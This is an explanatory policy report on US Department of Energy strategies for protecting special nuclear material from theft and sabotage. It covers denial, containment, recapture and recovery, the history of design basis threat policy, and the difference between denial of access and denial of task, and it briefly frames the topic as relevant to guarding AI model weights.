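# Denial, Containment and Recapture: How Guard Forces Protect Nuclear Material, and What Follows for AI Model Weights

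## What do denial, containment, recapture and recovery mean?

Nuclear security protects plutonium, enriched uranium and the places that hold them from thieves and saboteurs. It relies on fences, sensors, vaults, careful bookkeeping and armed guards. Planners have to decide what the guards should try to achieve once an attack is under way. The guards can try to stop the attackers before they reach the material, which planners call denial. Or they can try to keep the attackers from leaving with it (containment) and then take it back, either on the site (recapture) or after it has left (recovery). The people who guard the weights of an advanced AI model, the learned numbers that make the model work, face a similar choice, except that a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place.

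Much of the public vocabulary comes from the US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates commercial reactors and fuel plants. According to NRC's overview page, *Physical Protection*, the commission sets the security requirements and checks compliance, and the companies it licenses provide the protection. Both agencies scale the protection to how dangerous the material at a site is.

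### Which material, and how much of it

US law uses the term "special nuclear material" for plutonium and for uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. Nobody can make a nuclear explosive without such material, and some of it is much easier to turn into a weapon than the rest. DOE's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023) explained that the department grades the material so that the greatest control goes to the types and quantities "that can be most effectively used in a nuclear explosive device". DOE has since cancelled that order, but its table of four categories is unchanged in *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), the DOE order now in force.

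A material's category depends on its weight and its attractiveness, a letter from A to E that reflects how much work it would take to make a weapon from it. An assembled weapon is level A and always Category I. Level B covers metal ingots, major weapon components and other material that can be converted directly; 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in that form is Category I. For oxides and similar compounds, level C, the Category I thresholds are 6 kg and 20 kg. Low-grade material, level D, never exceeds Category II in any quantity, and level E, which includes highly irradiated forms, is always Category IV. Smaller amounts fall into lower categories. Plutonium metal between 400 g and 2 kg is Category II, for instance, and anything under 200 g is Category IV.

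A site that holds a mixture of levels has to convert the amounts to a common level before adding them. DOE counts a kilogram of level C plutonium as a third of a kilogram of level B, which is the ratio of the two thresholds. For example, a hypothetical building holds 1 kg of plutonium metal (level B) and 4.5 kg of plutonium oxide (level C). Each holding is Category II by itself, but the effective total is 1 + 4.5/3 = 2.5 kg, which puts the building in Category I.

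The sum covers material that is already in one place. Roll-up is the theft of several smaller quantities that together reach a higher category. Suppose three separate rooms each hold 0.8 kg of plutonium metal. Each room is Category II, but anyone who could empty all three would have 2.4 kg, a Category I quantity, so a site that guarded each room only to the Category II standard would give the combined material too little protection.

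DOE has defined this problem, called roll-up, in different ways. In DOE's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), a draft contractor requirements document for the companies that run its sites, the question was whether thefts from more than one location within the same fenced Protected Area could add up to Category I. Under the 2026 order, the question is whether the attackers a site plans against could move the material to a single place and finish what they came to do, and a federal official decides which holdings need the analysis. DOE's *Physical Protection Program* (2021), which the 2026 order cancelled, required sites to protect the material at the higher category if roll-up was credible. If an analysis had found that it was not, the site had to keep the measures behind that finding in place.

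The same category number can mean different things at different agencies. The NRC's export rules have three categories, while DOE has four. The NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* puts unirradiated uranium-233 in the top category at 2 kg. DOE uses the same threshold for uranium-233 metal but sets it at 6 kg for an oxide.

### The attackers, the guards and the ground between them

A vault that would stop two burglars may not stop a trained team, so a site's protection can only be judged against a specified attacker. The design basis threat is the official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat: how many there are, what they can do, what they carry and how they operate. It changes as intelligence changes. Hojnacke (2021), in *Office of Security Policy Update*, told DOE's contractors that the version approved in September 2020 reflected the latest information from the intelligence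 agencies. Under the 2026 order, the design basis threat remains the baseline for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for the weapons programme. DOE's other branches now develop their own attacker descriptions from threat results for each site, so two DOE sites may plan against rather different attackers.

The protective force is the armed officers who meet those attackers. Fighting is a small part of their job. DOE's *Protection Program Defensive Planning For Fixed Facilities* (2012), a technical standard for planning a site's defence, lists routine duties that include controlling entry, checking doors and gates, watching alarms and directing traffic. In the same standard, any actual attack is expected to be "brief and violent", which is why so much of the response is planned in advance.

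The 1997 draft divides a site into layers of security areas. A Limited Area holds classified matter and Category III material. A Protected Area holds Category II material and is surrounded by physical barriers and intrusion sensors. Category I material belongs in a Material Access Area, which sits inside a Protected Area and has its own walls and controls. A Vital Area, also inside a Protected Area, holds equipment whose loss would be dangerous. DOE's *Safeguards and Security Glossary of Terms* (1995) had defined the Material Access Area as a place for Category I quantities; the draft widened the definition to include Category II material that could credibly be combined into a Category I quantity.

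These boundaries control what leaves as well as what enters. Under the draft, a site can generally skip searching people at an inner fence if guards have already searched them to the same standard at an outer one. The exception is the Material Access Area, where staff must search everyone entering or leaving, regardless of any searches further out. The exit search is a routine form of containment, meant to stop an employee with material in a pocket as much as an armed gang.

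### Theft needs a way out, and sabotage does not

A thief has to reach the material and then get away with it, so guards who arrive too late to prevent the first still have a chance to stop the escape. A saboteur who wants to scatter radioactive material, or wreck the equipment that keeps it under control, doesn't need to escape. The sabotage has succeeded once the release begins, and catching the saboteur at the gate afterwards doesn't protect the people downwind.

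DOE's 1997 draft lists different strategies for theft and sabotage. Against theft of special nuclear material, it lists denial, containment, recapture or recovery, and pursuit, in that order. Against sabotage, it lists denial, containment, and then mitigation, such as shelters, emergency warnings, evacuation and smaller stocks of hazardous material. The sabotage list has no counterpart to recapture or recovery. Containment also fits sabotage less well, since confining saboteurs beside their target would hardly help; it presumably means confining them before they reach it. The draft's chapter on sabotage names only denial and mitigation as strategies for sites to document.

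Theft and sabotage often threaten the same object. Under the draft, a site had to treat every theft target made of special nuclear material as a potential sabotage target too. Some attackers are not clearly thieves or saboteurs, because they might want to use the material without removing it. The draft required denial for Category I material partly because intruders might assemble a crude nuclear device on the spot.

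The draft sets a different strategy for classified matter, based on detecting or deterring disclosure, tampering, loss and unauthorized removal. The strategy does not include recapture or recovery, which makes sense because getting a stolen document back does not undo the disclosure if someone has already read it.

### The terms themselves

DOE's 2012 standard defines three kinds of mission for a guard force. In a denial of access mission, the guards engage and defeat the attackers before they reach the material or asset. In a denial of task mission, the guards prevent the attackers from completing specific tasks, a looser requirement that can leave attackers some time at the target. In a containment mission, the guards prevent "an adversary or SNM" (special nuclear material) from leaving a particular space, structure or facility.

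The "or" in that last definition matters because guards can contain the material without containing the attackers, as when they let the attackers run but keep the plutonium. If an accomplice has already carried the plutonium off, surrounding all the remaining attackers does not contain it.

The standard's list of definitions has no entries for recapture, recovery or pursuit, so their meanings have to be inferred from its planning sections. Re-entry and recapture take place when attackers have reached the target area and guards go back in to regain control of it. If special nuclear material is at risk, regaining control of the material comes first. DOE tells planners to plan for the possibility of hostages, but states that the security of nuclear assets takes priority over personnel. Pursuit and recovery begin when attackers leave the site with an asset. Local and federal police become important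 at that point, and DOE advises sites to keep current written agreements with them about who will do what.

In that last pair, pursuit is the chase and recovery is its intended result. The 2026 order uses the legal phrase "fresh pursuit" and requires each site's contractor to write procedures for following suspected criminals across jurisdictional lines.

Official documents do not use these terms consistently. The 1997 draft treats "recapture/recovery" as one strategy and lists pursuit beside it. DOE (2003), a standard on what the department's security staff need to know, kept the same grouping, with a "recapture/recovery or pursuit strategy should containment fail". By 2012, recapture was grouped with re-entry, on the site, and recovery with pursuit, off it. The 2021 order then used "Mission Recovery" as one of four objectives in a site's plan, after protection, mitigation and incident response,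 where it seems to mean getting the site's work going again rather than regaining stolen material. The 2012 division is the most useful because it is based on a physical fact, whether the material is still on the site. From here on, recapture means retaking a building or material that attackers hold on the site, and recovery means finding and regaining material that has left.

The meanings of "denial" and "containment" vary too. The 1997 draft also uses "denial" for keeping explosives and firearms out of a facility, and the 2026 order lists "material containment" among the ordinary controls on inventory, alongside surveillance and portal monitors.

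None of these documents is a binding national doctrine, and the draft was never more than a draft. DOE issued a physical protection manual under the same number in December 2002, and later cancelled that too. Under the 2012 standard, DOE's technical standards create requirements only if a contract, a plan or another DOE document adopts them, and the 2026 order does not adopt this one. The order came with a much wider revision of DOE's rules, and Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 directives revised or cancelled. Under the order, each site chooses its physical protection strategy in a plan that a federal official approves. However, cancelled requirements that are already written into a contract stay there until someone changes the contract. The definitions are best read as the working language of the field over some thirty years, and a given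 site's present obligations may differ.

### One site, several lines

In an attack, the strategies would follow one another, though they look like alternatives on paper. At a hypothetical site with a vault inside a building inside a fence, the guards are fighting for denial while the attackers are between the fence and the vault. If the attackers reach the vault, they haven't stolen anything yet, and the guards' task becomes containment, which means holding the exits. If the exits hold, the attackers still have the material, so containment must be followed by recapture, in which someone goes in and retakes it. If the exits fail, the task becomes recovery, which means pursuing the attackers to get the material back.

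The 1997 draft prescribes denial where access to Category I material would be an unacceptable risk, and containment to prevent the removal of material in Category II or above that could roll up to Category I. If either fails, recapture, recovery or pursuit "would then be required", and the draft describes rapid-reaction forces as vital to recapture and recovery. A site with a denial mission must therefore prepare for the other missions too.

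The 2012 standard favors denial even more firmly, describing defeating the attackers before they reach the target as the "gold standard" for any defensive plan. Yet it also calls for the same sites to keep a recapture reserve available throughout a battle, usually a Special Response Team (officers with extra training for assaults), and to count that reserve separately from the guards who are trying to prevent access. It calls for every armed officer to be trained to support pursuit and recovery as well, because if attackers have managed to leave with an asset, the guard force has probably taken heavy losses and the pursuit will fall to whoever is left.

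Denial and containment sites differ in the line that planners build the guard force to hold, though both will have plans for the lines behind it. If attackers get inside the vault at a denial site, the main plan has failed and the guards are working from contingencies. Planners at a containment site have allowed for attackers entering the vault and judged it acceptable, provided nothing gets out.

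The lines also draw on the same officers, so any officer held in reserve is unavailable for the defence in front of the vault. DOE lets the commander send the reserve in early if that would decide the battle, but warns that doing so too soon may leave too little strength to retake the target.

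## Why must some sites stop attackers before they reach the material?

Containment makes sense when attackers must get out to cause harm, as in a theft. But some attackers might be able to cause a nuclear explosion on site or scatter plutonium into the air, and trapping them in the building would not prevent that.

Suppose attackers reach a vault six minutes after the first alarm, guards cover every exit by minute eight, and an assault team is ready to go in at minute thirty. Against thieves this is a good result, because the material is still in the building. But the attackers have had twenty-four minutes to do whatever they can inside, and adding guards at the exits doesn't shorten that time. A faster assault would, but the walls and doors that delayed the attackers may also delay the guards. The surest remedy is to stop the attackers before they reach the vault.

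DOE's rules have included this argument since the 1990s. According to *Nuclear Security* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, DOE's Manual 5632.1C-1 called for denial wherever unauthorized access would pose an unacceptable risk. The purpose was to prevent any "unauthorized opportunity to credibly initiate a nuclear dispersal or detonation" and any chance to assemble a nuclear device on the spot from whatever material was there (an improvised nuclear device, in DOE's terms).

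The manual's test is whether attackers would have an opportunity to use the material, which is a much lower bar than whether they would succeed. Attackers who hold the material and can plausibly threaten to use it may not have to carry out the threat. A commander who believes them can't safely order the assault needed to recapture the material, and can't safely wait either. Denial prevents this standoff, and the commander doesn't have to judge during a gunfight whether the attackers know how to use what they hold.

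Outsiders have little evidence about how likely attackers are to succeed. DOE restricts knowledge of improvised nuclear devices so tightly that, according to GAO, some of its own sites had no information about their exposure. At least one official at a weapons site thought that nobody had fully worked out the scenarios. The case for denial therefore assumes that attackers could succeed, which most of the people who pay for it, and many who carry it out, have to take on trust. It is still reasonable to plan on this assumption, because wasting money on unneeded defenses is better than risking the destruction of a city.

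### Which Category I sites the argument covers

GAO described three objectives that DOE assigned according to the material and the attackers' likely purpose, so a Category I label does not by itself put a site under a denial rule. DOE could require denial of access where attackers might create an improvised nuclear device. It required denial of task where they might steal a finished weapon or test device, and containment, with recapture as soon as possible, where they were more likely to steal nuclear material.

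So two buildings with Category I material could have different strategies if specialists judged that intruders could use the material on the spot in only one of them. The material's category alone doesn't determine what intruders could do with it before guards retake the room.

Dispersal is harder to classify. In March 2002 DOE told Congressman Edward Markey about worst-case analyses at two of its sites. At the first, a release could measurably raise cancer deaths over several decades, though it would pose no immediate, acute health problem for the public. It could also cost up to billions of dollars to clean up and affect whether people could live tens of miles away. At the second, plutonium could contaminate several hundred square miles and eventually cause thousands of cancer deaths.

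DOE decided which facilities needed protection from radiological sabotage based on the acute dose that individuals would receive. GAO thought this criterion might be insufficient because a release that killed people slowly could fall below it. DOE had been even less concerned in 1998, when its Office of Security stated that terrorists would not find dispersal attractive at a site that met the baseline security requirements. The case for denial applies to any harm that attackers can complete inside the fence, but someone has to decide how much harm justifies the expense.

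### From "exclusion" to denial

The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Material and Vital Equipment* (1988) listed theft, diversion (moving material to an unauthorized place within the site), radiological sabotage and industrial sabotage as hostile acts, but not the on-site device. The list was not exhaustive, and classified threat guidance accompanied the order, so DOE may well have had the device in mind. But the published order contained no strategy built around it.

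Sites had to document "appropriate exclusion, containment, and neutralization strategies" for those acts. Exclusion is close to what DOE later called denial, though the order didn't rank it above the others. For Category I material, enough armed officers had to respond to a verified alarm "to contain and/or neutralize the adversaries" before they could complete their task. A site could meet that deadline by containment alone. For Category II material, the order set no such deadline and left the response to the site's own plan.

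Where access to the material was itself the danger, the manual required guards to stop attackers before they reached it, not just before they finished their task. DOE cancelled part of the manual in its 1995 security order, but the passage on denial apparently survived, because GAO still cited it in 2004. DOE's 1997 draft, from the same period, required denial of Category I material.

DOE had a written denial policy well before September 2001, but its guidance on denial had varied over the years, and sites had interpreted it differently. Some sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) planned to keep attackers away from the material altogether, while others planned to interrupt attackers who had already reached it. Most sites under the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up former weapons production plants, relied on containment, with recapture and recovery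 as fallbacks.

### The order that stalled

On 3 October 2001 the Secretary of Energy ordered every site, in a classified directive, to plan a move to denial. GAO found that the sites never finished carrying out the directive. They were confused about what the Secretary meant by denial, and those that did not already practise it were alarmed by the cost. Some estimated that full compliance would cost about $30 million to $200 million. For comparison, NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management together expected to spend nearly $900 million on physical security at all their sites in fiscal year 2004.

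The directive also required more testing, but the guards had no time for it. A security official at one NNSA site estimated that the directive would mean as many as 30 full-scale mock attacks a year. DOE had raised its alert level within hours of the September attacks, which meant more vehicle searches, more badge checks and more officers on duty. Each site spent an unplanned $18,000 to nearly $200,000 a week, mostly on overtime. DOE's inspector general found that overtime was leaving officers tired, less well trained and more likely to quit.

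The episode is good evidence of the practical limits of denial. A single strategy for every site was easy to order, but it treated a building where access could be catastrophic the same as one where access would be the first step of a theft. It also came at the same time as other demands on the same officers. GAO noted that one site delayed buying weapons and ammunition for use against armoured vehicles because the higher alert level was using up its money.

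### What "graded" changed

DOE had long graded its protection by the category of the material. Its design basis threat of May 2003 also varied the number of attackers that different sites had to prepare for. Under the previous version, from 1999, every site with any Category I material had to be able to defeat the same relatively small group. The 2003 policy required sites with complete weapons or test devices to prepare for a substantially larger group. It raised the number of attackers for other Category I sites by less, to roughly its early-1980s level.

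The same policy replaced the Secretary's blanket directive with strategies matched to the material and the attackers' likely aim. One NNSA site had to prevent attackers from completing the theft of a weapon. Other sites could contain thieves and recapture the material. If the Secretary decided that any of these sites had an improvised nuclear device concern, that site would have to switch to one of the two forms of denial.

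A site's strategy therefore determined where its guards had to stop attackers, while its threat level determined how many attackers they had to stop. DOE could require the most demanding strategy and still assume a fairly small attack. Officials in DOE's Office of Independent Oversight objected to this combination. They told GAO that a site where intruders could create a nuclear device should face the same requirements as a site with finished weapons, since the worst case at both was a nuclear detonation.

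DOE's Office of Security defended the lower numbers. It believed the intelligence agencies' higher estimate applied only to sites with finished weapons and test devices. It also regarded that estimate as a worldwide worst case over ten years, while DOE was planning for five years and for sites inside the United States, where terrorists would find it harder to operate. And it treated the estimate as a guide that policymakers could depart from.

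GAO replied to the first point that the intelligence estimate covered weapons and special nuclear material without distinguishing between them. On the second, the 2003 estimate had dropped an earlier distinction between threats abroad and threats at home. The third point had some merit, since the estimate allowed for policy judgement, but in 1999 DOE had adopted the intelligence agencies' number exactly. Officials at all levels told GAO that concern over resources had played a large role in the policy, which some called the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford.

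The disagreement is over whether planners should base the size of the attack they prepare for on how tempting the target is or on what would happen if the attack succeeded. Judging by temptation makes sense for theft, because a finished weapon is worth more to a thief than the metal for one. It makes much less sense when attackers could set off a nuclear device on site. Attackers who chose a site because they could cause an explosion there would have no reason to send a smaller team than they would send to steal a warhead.

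### Naming the sites with a device concern

The 2003 policy set up a team of weapons designers and security specialists to report on each site. Nazzaro (2004) explained in *Nuclear Security*, GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, that the Deputy Secretary of Energy had used the team's findings in early April 2004 to designate which sites had a concern. In February, however, five sites outside NNSA that held substantial quantities of Category I material had already approved their plans for meeting the new threat. Any of them that now had to change strategy would have to redo its plan, possibly at great cost, and security officials at these sites were unsure whether or how the guidance applied to them.

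Danielle Brian, executive director of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Congress that people with access to certain kinds of nuclear material could create a device very quickly. She said most sites with this vulnerability had until then aimed to contain attackers inside, but guards were now supposed to keep them out. She called the change a very important step, "if DOE can actually implement it".

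GAO recommended that DOE reconsider its graded threat approach at sites where attackers might build a nuclear device, and reported that the department agreed to re-examine parts of its 2003 policy. DOE issued new versions in 2004 and 2005. POGO later obtained two reports showing that fewer than half of eleven sites would meet the standard by the 2008 deadline.

A site can also reduce the number of places where it has to practise denial by moving its material into fewer buildings. Defending several half-empty buildings costs more than defending one full one. The Office of Environmental Management's security director told GAO that one site would have to clear and close two facilities and consolidate its material to meet the 2003 policy. Brian saw the planned removal of special nuclear material from one area of Los Alamos as the best evidence that the Secretary was listening.

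NNSA (2008) reported that by September 2008 it had reduced the number of storage locations and strengthened vaults. It had also adopted a "denial" strategy to cut off an enemy's access to a nuclear weapon or large stores of material, with "recapture and recovery" as a back-up to prevent anyone from escaping a site with the material. Preventing an escape is containment in this report's terms, so NNSA had kept containment and recapture as back-ups to denial.

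### Graded Security Protection and the return of the old name

In 2008 DOE also renamed the threat policy, when Order 470.3B replaced the design basis threat with a Graded Security Protection policy. POGO (2009) counted this as the fourth new security requirement in a series that began in 2003, and objected that it lowered the requirements at some sites. The dispute largely repeated the one in 2004, with DOE grading sites by how credible and attractive an attack was and its critics pointing to the consequences.

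Nobody without a clearance can work out how far the requirements fell, or where. But the frequent changes also did some damage. Some sites had told GAO that, with adequate funding, they might need as long as five years to meet the 2003 policy. By the end of the fifth year, DOE had revised or replaced that policy three times. New vaults take years to build, so a site that sizes its defences for one attacking force may find before they are finished that it should have planned for a different one.

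In 2016, DOE restored the name "Design Basis Threat" with Order 470.3C and kept the grading. By 2021, its public rules sorted assets into eight protection levels defined in the threat order. DOE required assets at the top three levels to be in a Material Access Area, as it did for Category I material, so those levels presumably include most of what this section covers. The levels still determined which attacks a site had to consider. Hojnacke (2023) listed among the changes to the threat order a scenario for drones acting alone that covered levels 2 to 4.

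For the top four levels, the 2021 physical protection order called for a strategy of "denial or containment", along with recapture, recovery or pursuit by an armed force. This is looser than the Secretary's 2001 directive. The public order did not specify which sites had to practise denial, because that depended on a vulnerability analysis and on the threat order. However, DOE required sites to use delay devices at chosen targets "to reduce reliance on PF [protective force] recapture/recovery operations". These devices could include sticky foam, cold smoke or high-intensity sound.

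The secret parts are mostly those an outsider would need to check the reasoning. The design basis threat is classified, as is its companion list of the weapons, tactics and capabilities that attackers might have. DOE also classifies the numerical values behind its high, medium and low risk ratings, and the site plans that record how much risk it has accepted. It is sensible to hide these things from attackers, but it means the public can't see where DOE has found the argument for denial convincing, even though they can follow the argument itself.

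### The position since August 2026

DOE approved Order 470.7, its current security order, on 5 August 2026. The order cancels eight others, including the 2021 orders on physical protection (473.1A) and protective forces (473.2A), for the facilities and activities named in its third section. That section covers every part of the department, including NNSA, and so covers DOE's Category I sites. DOE made only narrow exceptions. It left out work that the NRC regulates, allowed the head of the naval reactors programme to apply the order as he sees fit, and preserved the NNSA Administrator's legal power to set separate policies.

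The order mentions neither denial nor recapture, so since August no public, general DOE security order has required Category I sites to keep attackers away from their material. The classified threat order may still require denial. Order 470.7 does not cancel it, and NNSA sites still use it as their baseline. If its current version assigns strategies to sites, as the 2003 version did, little may have changed at the weapons plants. DOE approved another order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), on the same day as 470.7, with separate requirements to protect weapons from deliberate unauthorized use.

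Order 470.7 requires results, which DOE calls "effects-based performance outcomes", instead of setting detailed rules. The 2021 order specified things an inspector could check directly, such as the minimum strength of a vault and the gap between perimeter fences. The new order leaves vault construction, barriers, exit screening and storage locations to each site's plan. The contractor must analyse how well the whole system would work, meet the performance requirements in its contract, test its guards' essential tasks and report the results. Officers must be fit enough to arrive within the response times set for their site. The order itself sets no minimum probability of defeating an attack and no general deadline for stopping one.

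Still, only a federal official can accept a security risk, and the order forbids delegating that decision. Once the official approves a site's plan, the plan has the force of a DOE order, and a contractor who violates it may face civil penalties. A site whose approved plan calls for denial is therefore bound to that strategy.

The Department of Energy (DOE) had already tried this approach on a smaller scale. Under its *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025), the Office of Nuclear Energy's facilities stopped using the design basis threat and planned against local threat assessments instead. A security plan took effect if federal reviewers did not object within five business days. The 2026 order drops that deadline and requires approval, but it loosens another rule. Officials in the nuclear energy office had to consult DOE's Material Risk Review Committee before deciding whether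 attackers could combine smaller holdings. Under the new order, officials consult the committee only if they think it necessary.

The Department of Energy explained the wider rewriting of its rules in a press release, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026). It said outdated and duplicative requirements took scientists away from their work, and it promised to maintain rigorous security. Flexibility may also improve security. The 2001 directive showed what can happen when headquarters imposes one strategy on sites with different problems. A local planner who knows the building may get more protection from the same money.

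Local officials may choose containment because it is cheaper, even at a site that needs denial. To avoid this mistake, they need to know whether intruders could use the material where it lies, and in 2004 officials at some sites did not. They also need colleagues with time to check the analysis. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO found in October that staff cuts had reduced the government's oversight of nuclear material security, and that NNSA had lost more staff than it had recently gained.

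Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, had already added the new order to its contract and removed the two 2021 orders by 18 August, thirteen days after approval. At a weapons plant, changing the contract will be easier than changing the vaults, the guard posts and the size of the force, which the old requirements shaped.

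## What is the difference between denying access and denying the task?

The sites that disagreed about what "denial" required were split between two missions that DOE's 2012 standard calls denial of access and denial of task. Under denial of access, the defender has lost once attackers reach the asset, even if they then do nothing, while under denial of task the defender has lost only once they finish a particular act. Suppose attackers break into a vault at minute six and need eight more minutes for what they came to do, and guards stop them at minute nine. The guards have succeeded under denial of task, because the attackers still needed five more minutes, but they have failed under denial of access, because the attackers had already reached the asset.

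Planners who rely on denial of task also have to specify which task they are trying to prevent, while those who rely on denial of access don't need to know what the attackers want. Stealing material, scattering it, detonating a weapon and building an improvised device take different amounts of time, so a plan that leaves guards ample time to stop one may leave no margin for stopping another.

Planners do need to decide what counts as access, which the 2012 definition leaves open. Attackers cutting into a vault are already inside the building but haven't touched the material. If the planners draw the line at the vault, the cutting is part of the approach, and guards who stop it have denied access. If they draw it at the outer wall, the attackers already have access. The vault delays the attackers equally either way, so a site could change its result in an exercise just by moving the line.

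### What denial of task depends on

A site that lets attackers reach the asset relies on an estimate of how long they will need there. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Response Forces and Protective Strategy* (2025), a set of training slides on protecting research reactors from sabotage, planners work out attackers' timelines from time-and-motion studies and from data on how long barriers hold. These figures reflect the people and tools tested, and real attackers may be faster, so the site needs to use the shortest credible estimate. In the example above, eight minutes might be a fair average, but a well-rehearsed team that needed only three would finish at minute nine, just as the guards arrived.

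The Department of Energy wanted these estimates from all its sites. Its *Protective Force Program Manual* (2000) required response plans to support interrupting and defeating attackers "before completion of adversary task times", whether the strategy was containment or denial. Misjudging how long attackers would need inside the vault is more serious at a denial of task site, where the main plan may not work at all as a result, than at a denial of access site, where the error weakens a fallback.

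The guards also have to know when the task begins. DOE warned planners in 2012 that a barrier without detection and assessment has little value unless nobody can get through it. If a wall takes twenty minutes to breach but the first alarm sounds only when the hole is finished, the wall gives the guards no extra time to respond. An alarm at the vault door shows when the attackers arrived but may not show how far they have got since. If the guards cannot see into the room, the only safe assumption is that the attackers started work at once.

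An insider who is authorized to handle the material already has legitimate access, so there may be no break-in to detect, and the guards can only prevent the task. Even a site committed to denial of access therefore needs some form of denial of task for its own workforce. This is one reason for rules that require people to work in pairs or under observation. DOE's 2021 order required automated entry systems at the most sensitive areas to be capable of admitting people only when two or more authorized users completed the entry procedure together. DOE's 1997 draft suggested closer surveillance of the material where staff had hands-on access to Category I quantities.

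### Making the task take longer

If attackers can finish their task before the guards arrive, the site can try to make the task take longer. In its 2021 order, DOE told sites to delay "access, removal, or unauthorized use" of their most important assets. A device that delays one of these may not delay the others. A thick door slows access but doesn't slow use once it is open. A heavy container that is hard to open may slow use, but it won't prevent removal if attackers can carry it off unopened.

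The vault is the basic means of delay. Under the 2021 order, a site worked out how long its vault had to resist forced entry and chose the wall thickness to match. The vault had to provide at least as much delay as about 20 cm (8 inches) of reinforced concrete. DOE dropped that minimum in 2026, but the method still makes sense because the delay needed depends on how far away the guards are.

A vault delays attackers only while the material is inside it. When workers take the material out for processing, attackers may have much less to get through, so guards may have less time to respond during the working day than at night. A single estimate of how long the attackers' task takes can hide this difference.

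One answer is an activated barrier, which stays out of the way until an alarm or an operator sets it off. Activated barriers suit places where people work, because a permanent obstacle that delayed attackers by ten minutes would delay the staff by the same amount every day. In 2021 DOE allowed them at vaults where analysis called for a longer delay. Under the DOE draft of 1997, a site could store some directly usable Category I material outside a vault if the material had extra protection, such as an activated barrier or a guard response station in the same place.

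Sticky foam and pop-up barriers physically obstruct attackers, while obscurants such as cold smoke make it hard for them to see. People can still move through smoke, but they have more trouble finding things and doing careful work with their hands, so the task takes longer. DOE required planners to consider an obscurant's density against the time it took to deploy. Smoke that needs two minutes to fill a room is useless against a task that takes one minute. Sites also had to evaluate how much delay each dispensed material actually caused, protect the controls and dispensers from tampering, and keep them apart.

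The same device can serve either form of denial, depending largely on where it is. In 2012, DOE grouped activated barriers and obscurants together as "denial of access/denial of task systems". Foam in the corridor outside a vault delays the attackers' arrival, while foam released around the material delays what they do after arriving. The second kind of delay doesn't help a site where attackers succeed just by reaching the material.

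These systems have drawbacks that concrete doesn't. They have to go off at the right moment, so they depend on detection even more than a wall does. They can also hurt people. Some are designed to be lethal, and the Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Lethal Activated Denial Systems* (2010) set the minimum safety functions that such a system needed before a site could deploy it. Every safeguard against accidental activation could also stop the system from going off in an attack. The guards also have to cope with whatever the system releases. If smoke adds five minutes to the attackers' task but the guards have to wait four minutes before they can see to act, the site has gained one minute.

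### When denial of task is too risky

Some tasks are too short for any of this to help. In *Testimony of Danielle Brian*, Brian said that building a nuclear device from certain kinds of material would take minutes. If planners accept this, they can't responsibly let attackers reach the material and count on stopping them afterwards, because a minute's delay in assessing an alarm or a wrong turn by the response team could use up all the time available to stop them.

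Denying access has an advantage when nobody knows how long the task would take, or when nobody at the site is allowed to know. GAO found that some sites had not been told about improvised devices, and those sites could hardly have set their guards a deadline for preventing one. To deny access, planners still have to estimate how long attackers would take to arrive, but that depends on distances, fences and walls that the site can measure and test itself.

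Attackers can also do the harm by making a credible threat, which takes only as long as saying it. DOE's 1997 draft gave this as a reason for denial. If the threat becomes credible as soon as attackers reach the material, they have completed their task on arrival, and releasing smoke or foam after that is too late. Denial of task then requires stopping them before they reach the material, just as denial of access does.

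None of this makes denial of access the right choice everywhere. DOE's public documents don't explain why the 2003 policy chose denial of task for finished weapons, but a likely reason is that stealing a weapon takes a series of physical steps, and a site can time each step and make it take longer. If attackers would need forty minutes to free and remove a weapon, a rule that counts an open door as failure would force the site to spend heavily on protecting the first few minutes. The same money might do more good by extending the forty minutes to sixty.

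### Two strategies at one site

A site can use different strategies for different targets. The National Nuclear Security Administration's slides describe a hypothetical research reactor with both sabotage and theft targets, each with its own definition of failure, main strategy and fallback.

| | Sabotage targets | Theft targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have succeeded when | they are in a target area with the equipment and time to finish the sabotage | they have taken the material outside the Protected Area |
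| Main strategy | denial of access (denial of task) | containment |
| Fallback | minimize and mitigate the harm | locate and recover the material |

The theft target in the slides is fuel containing about 51 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75%, or 10 kg of uranium-235. Thieves would have to enrich it further to make a practical weapon, so it isn't dangerous in their hands the way plutonium metal might be. Guards can therefore let thieves reach the fuel, as long as the thieves can't get it out. Sabotage of the reactor, by contrast, could do its damage on the spot.

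Denial and containment need guards in different places. In the slides, responders protect sabotage targets by moving to positions from which they can keep attackers out of the target areas. To prevent theft, responders slow the attackers on their way to the fuel store and cover the routes out, while local police set up roadblocks and a tactical team comes to retake the area. Containment can therefore use people who are still on the road when the attack begins, but denial mostly can't, and the slides favour a force on or near the site partly because attackers may need so little time.

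In the first minutes of an attack, the guards may not know which plan applies, since thieves and saboteurs come through the same fence. If a small force goes to the exits and the intruders turn out to be saboteurs, the reactor is undefended. If the guards cover the reactor first and the intruders are thieves, the thieves may get a head start, but they still have to carry the fuel past the boundary. When there are too few guards to do both, it is safer to assume sabotage until there is evidence of theft, because they have less time to stop sabotage.

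The fallbacks matter even at a site that is confident of its denial plan. The Department of Energy's *Malevolent Events and Denial Protection Strategy* (2006) addressed whether a site with such a plan could leave deliberate releases out of its emergency planning. The question arose because "denial" was typically understood to mean that terrorists would never gain access. DOE answered that planners should consider any facility with significant quantities of hazardous material a potential target and limit their scenarios only by what the design basis threat allowed.

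The slides blur the two strategies by writing "denial of access (denial-of-task)", as if they were almost the same. Guards are positioned to keep attackers out of the target areas, which is denial of access. But by the slides' own test, attackers who get in haven't yet succeeded, because they also need the equipment and time to finish. The guards can still stop them from finishing, which is denial of task, and they switch to limiting the damage only once the sabotage is complete. The difference can be large at a power reactor, where attackers may have to disable several pieces of equipment to cause serious damage.

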